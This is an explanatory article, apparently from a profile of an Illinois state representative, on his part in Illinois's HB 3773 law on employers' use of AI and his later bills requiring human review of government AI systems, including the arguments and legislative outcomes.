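Rashid helped pass House Bill 3773, Illinois's law on employers' use of AI. Jaime Andrade, a Chicago Democrat, filed the bill and steered it through the House, and Rashid became chief co-sponsor eight days before the final vote. Rashid has since been the lead sponsor of two bills that would set stricter rules for government employers, but neither has reached a vote of the full House.

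### His part in House Bill 3773

Andrade filed HB 3773 on February 17, 2023, the same day Rashid filed his task force bill. HB 3773 missed a deadline that March and stayed in the Rules Committee until January 2024. An earlier Andrade bill, House Bill 53 from 2021, required employers to provide demographic data on applicants when AI software decided who got a first interview, according to a May 2024 statement from the Illinois House Democrats.

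The House passed HB 3773 on April 19, 2024, by 106–0, with one member voting present. Senator Javier Cervantes then replaced the whole text, and the Senate passed his version 57–0 on May 15. Rashid signed on the next day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* (2024). He was the only chief co-sponsor, though seven other House members had been co-sponsors since early April. The House accepted the Senate's version 100–15 on May 24. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on August 9 as Public Act 103-0804, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

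Rashid joined the bill late, but he may have presented it on the day of the final vote. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2024) lists Andrade as excused that morning. If Andrade stayed away, another member had to present the bill, and Rashid was the obvious choice because he was the only chief co-sponsor. That would also explain why he joined when he did, but the bill's history doesn't name the member who presented it.

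The history doesn't include reasons for the 15 votes against the bill either. Nobody in the House had voted against the earlier, narrower version, so the Senate's changes probably caused the opposition, though no senator voted against them.

### How the bill changed

Andrade's original bill dealt with "predictive data analytics", software that uses past data to predict outcomes. An employer using it could not reject an applicant because of race, or because of a zip code that served as a proxy for race. A second part put similar limits on companies that judge whether consumers are creditworthy. The House later widened the employment part to cover "biographical information, such as race or zip code".

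Cervantes's version dropped the credit part and took a different approach to employment. The final text, in LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* (2024), adds three rules to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination law:

- An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability.
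- An employer may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic.
- An employer must notify employees when it uses AI for the decisions the law covers.

Those decisions include recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. The law applies to state and local government and to nearly every other employer in the state, including anyone who employs at least one person for 20 weeks of the year. Its definition of AI includes software that only makes recommendations, so an employer can't avoid the law by having a manager make the final choice.

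Suppose a warehouse company uses software to rank 200 job applicants, half Black and half white, by how long they are likely to stay. The software has learned from old staff records that workers from certain zip codes stay longer. It recommends 50 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants, and the company interviews only those 70. If the zip codes are a proxy for race, the company's use of the software would be illegal under both the original bill and the final law.

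If the company deleted the zip codes, but the software found similar patterns in the applicants' high schools and previous employers and recommended the same 70 people, the company probably would not have violated the original bill. It may still violate the final law, because the effect on Black applicants counts whether or not anyone intended it. The law has no numerical test for how large a gap is too large, so the Department of Human Rights or a court would have to decide. Failing to give notice that it was using the software would be a separate violation, even if the software had treated both groups equally.

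The wording leaves some doubt about whether job applicants must receive that notice. The law requires notice to "an employee", and its definition of that word mentions apprenticeship applicants but not ordinary job applicants. Lawyers have generally assumed that job applicants count too, which makes sense because the law covers recruitment and hiring.

The law also does not require employers to test software for bias. Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, a law firm's summary, contrasts this with New York City, which requires bias audits. The warehouse company might therefore never discover the gap in its results, and a rejected applicant would see only their own rejection. This is a serious weakness because the law depends on a system's overall effect. The AI task force later recommended independent audits.

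### How accurately did Rashid describe it?

When the bill passed, Rashid said it would stop AI from "considering factors such as race or zip codes" when employers make decisions about workers. That description fits the version the House had passed in April better than the final law, which bans the use of zip codes only as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An employer could still use them for other purposes, such as checking that a delivery driver lives near a depot. Rashid also left out the law's broadest parts, the notice requirement and the rule on discriminatory effects. Senator Javier Cervantes described the ban in similar terms but mentioned the notice requirement.

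The rest of the House Democrats' statement was less accurate. It described a ban on using neighborhoods, websites visited and music preferences in employment or credit applications. The Senate had removed the credit provisions nine days earlier, and the final text doesn't mention websites or music. The law doesn't ban employers from using such data, but they could break it by using the data in a way that had a discriminatory effect. The House Democrats repeated the claim about credit after Pritzker signed the bill. Rashid's own comments were only about employment.

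### The law still has no detailed rules

HB 3773 requires the Illinois Department of Human Rights to decide when and how employers must give notice. The department published proposed rules on May 15, 2026, and invited comments until June 29, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026).

The proposal would have required employers to give notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a covered decision, even if it played a minor part. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists what the notice would have contained: the product and its developer, the decision it affected, its purpose and the data it collected, the jobs involved, a contact person, and the right to ask for a reasonable accommodation. Employers would have had to notify job applicants and unions as well as current staff, which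 would have removed the doubt about applicants.

Noah Finley, the Illinois director of the small-business association NFIB, had already told the department that the notice and record-keeping requirements in a draft of the rules would place an unreasonable burden on small businesses. When the department postponed the rules on June 2, it instead cited the need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies", as Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported. The department canceled the public hearing planned for June 10 and didn't set a new date.

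The department does not appear to have published new rules since then. The law still applies, so employers must give notice even though they have no official guidance on what to include or when to send it.

### His first bill on human review

Rashid himself has tried to regulate how governments use automated decision-making systems. On February 7, 2025, he filed House Bill 3720, the Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped state agencies, and anyone acting for them, from using these systems for certain functions without continuous human review. It would also have required agencies to assess each system's purpose and performance and send the results to the governor and the General Assembly.

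Amy Briel, another House Democrat, filed House Bill 3567 the same day, with an identical official summary. Rashid became a chief co-sponsor of her bill on March 12, and 23 other members signed on over the following week, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3567* (2025). His bill had no co-sponsors, so supporters seem to have chosen to back hers.

Both bills went to the cybersecurity committee, missed its deadline without a vote and returned to the Rules Committee on March 21, 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3720* (2025) lists no action after that day. Briel's bill got a second chance in March 2026 but missed another deadline two weeks later.

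### What House Bill 4980 would require

Rashid had already filed a more ambitious bill, House Bill 4980, on February 4, 2026. The *Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Act* would cover local governments as well as state agencies and give public employees and their unions new rights.

The bill would apply to public bodies and to contractors and subcontractors acting for them. It would not cover private companies with no government work, although HB 3773 would still apply to them. Rashid's committee amendment added job applicants to the definition of "employee".

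A public employer would need "meaningful and continuing human review" when it used an automated system to run a public assistance program, or in ways that could harm employees or affect their legal rights. Reviewers would need training, enough time, an understanding of the system's limits and likely errors, and the ability to change the decision. They would have to use their own judgment, check that the data were accurate, and consider information from outside any electronic monitoring, such as a supervisor's evaluation. They would also have to reject any result they couldn't confirm independently. Predictions would have difficulty meeting that standard, because nobody can confirm in advance that a worker will quit.

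Employees would have to be told about an automated decision by the time they received it. They could then appeal it and have a person review it without relying on the system.

**Impact assessments.** The employer would have to assess a system 30 days before first using it, again at least every two years, and before any major change. An independent auditor would have to sign the first assessment. The auditor could not have worked on the system, or for a company that sold or used it, in the previous five years. The assessments would test for discrimination, accessibility, privacy, security and effects on pay and working conditions. If an assessment found biased or inaccurate results, the employer would have to stop using that function immediately and fix the problem. Employers would publish the assessments online but could remove some sensitive details.

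The bill goes beyond reviewing decisions and would also protect public jobs from automation. Before buying or using a system, a public employer would have to notify the union and negotiate with it. The system could not lead to layoffs, shorter hours or lower benefits, or take over work that employees do now or would ordinarily do in the future. The bill has no exception for changes that a union accepts. If a county's staff sort applications by hand, for example, the county could not give that task to a covered system even if everyone kept their jobs.

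**Enforcement.** Employees and unions could complain to the state Department of Labor within 180 days. The department could order an employer to rehire someone with back pay, and each violation would carry a $5,000 penalty. Employees and unions could also sue directly, including on behalf of others in the same position. A worker who lost $20,000 in pay could recover $40,000, twice that amount, plus other damages, attorney's fees and up to $500 per violation.

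The bill is also meant to protect employees who refuse to follow a system's output, but its wording is faulty. It lists five conditions joined by "and", so an employee would apparently have to meet all of them. They include that the employer failed to correct the output after a warning, that there was no time to correct it, and that the employee was acting together with coworkers. Few people would qualify unless a court read the list more generously.

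### Does the bill ban AI in hiring?

According to a March 2026 statement from the Illinois House Democrats, HB 4980 would ban some uses outright, including automated systems in hiring, firing, promotion and performance evaluation. The official synopsis mentions human review but not a ban.

The House Democrats are right that the bill contains one. Human review is the condition in Section 10(a), but Section 10(c) prohibits certain uses without making any exception for it. Public employers could not use an automated decision-making system:

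- in hiring, evaluation, discipline, promotion, firing or other employment conditions
- to predict a worker's or applicant's behavior, beliefs, personality or emotional state
- to cut someone's pay for time spent exercising legal rights
- with facial, gait or emotion recognition

But the ban is much narrower than it sounds. The bill defines an automated decision-making system as software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions "without any meaningful human review", so the ban does not cover software that gets such a review.

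A county would break the ban if it used software to rank applicants for a clerk's job and a manager simply accepted the ranking. If a trained manager checked each application and could overrule the software, the county could argue that the bill doesn't apply. It might then also avoid the impact assessment, the notice and the bargaining. The bill would therefore probably allow hiring software with real human review, which is closer to the synopsis than to the press statement.

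Rashid probably did not intend this. The definition makes Section 10(a) circular, because the section requires human review of systems that are defined as having none. A court might look for another reading to avoid that result, but the committee amendment did not change the definition. Deleting the five words about human review would solve the problem, but it would also extend the hiring ban to much of the software that governments use to sort applications, even when a person made every decision.

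### The arguments over the bill

Rashid argued that without the bill, AI could evaluate, discipline, hire and fire workers "without any notice or recourse". He added that these systems "often get it wrong", so people would lose their jobs and public services would get worse. He gave no figures or Illinois cases in the statement.

He overstated his point about notice and recourse. HB 3773, which covers state and local government, had taken effect more than two months earlier, so public employers already had to give notice when they used AI in these decisions, and workers could challenge discrimination. But HB 3773 doesn't help someone whom a system treats wrongly for other reasons, such as a mix-up between two workers' attendance records. The best argument for HB 4980 is that it would give that person an appeal and a human reviewer.

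The unions emphasized bargaining more. Tim Drea, president of the Illinois AFL-CIO, said workers deserve "a seat at the table" when AI affects their jobs. Roberta Lynch, executive director of AFSCME Council 31, called the bill "a strong first step" toward preventing misuse in the public sector. Both organizations had members on the task force, which had recommended giving workers a say in how employers use AI. Both have a direct interest in the bill, since it would protect their members' work and let unions sue.

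The Illinois State Association of Counties opposes the bill. In *Human Control of AI Act* (2026), its staff accept that the bill would protect vulnerable people but object to the cost. They argue that many small and mid-sized counties lack the expertise for repeated audits, that human checks would slow benefits, and that counties would face expensive lawsuits. They also point out that the bill would make the use of AI a mandatory subject of bargaining.

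The objection about cost is convincing for small counties, which would need an outside auditor for a new system even if it affected few people. The objection about delays may be understated. ISACo's staff describe human checks on decisions to deny, reduce or end benefits, but the bill would require review of any function related to running a public assistance program, including straightforward approvals. Limiting the requirement to decisions that hurt an applicant would keep most of the protection and remove much of the delay.

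ISACo's warning about lawsuits is partly mistaken. Its staff write that people harmed by a system could sue the county, but the bill lets only employees and their unions sue. A resident who wrongly lost housing aid could not sue under the bill, and would not get the notice or appeal that employees would. The bill does much less for benefit recipients than Rashid's comments about public services might suggest.

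Published objections to HB 4980 from other public employers or business groups are hard to find. NFIB's complaints were about the HB 3773 rules, and HB 4980 would affect most of its members only if they did government work. Contractors would have more reason to object, since they would face the same audits and lawsuits as the agencies that hired them.

### What happened to HB 4980

The bill had far more support than Rashid's 2025 version. By March 19, 2026, it had 22 co-sponsors, including Andrade. That day the Labor and Commerce Committee approved it 18–9. The same committee had voted 27–0 for HB 3773 two years earlier, when that bill required much less of employers.

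HB 4980 reached second reading on the House floor on April 10 but never got a final vote. It missed the deadline and returned to the Rules Committee on April 17, the same day as Rashid's chatbot bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4980* (2026) lists no later action.
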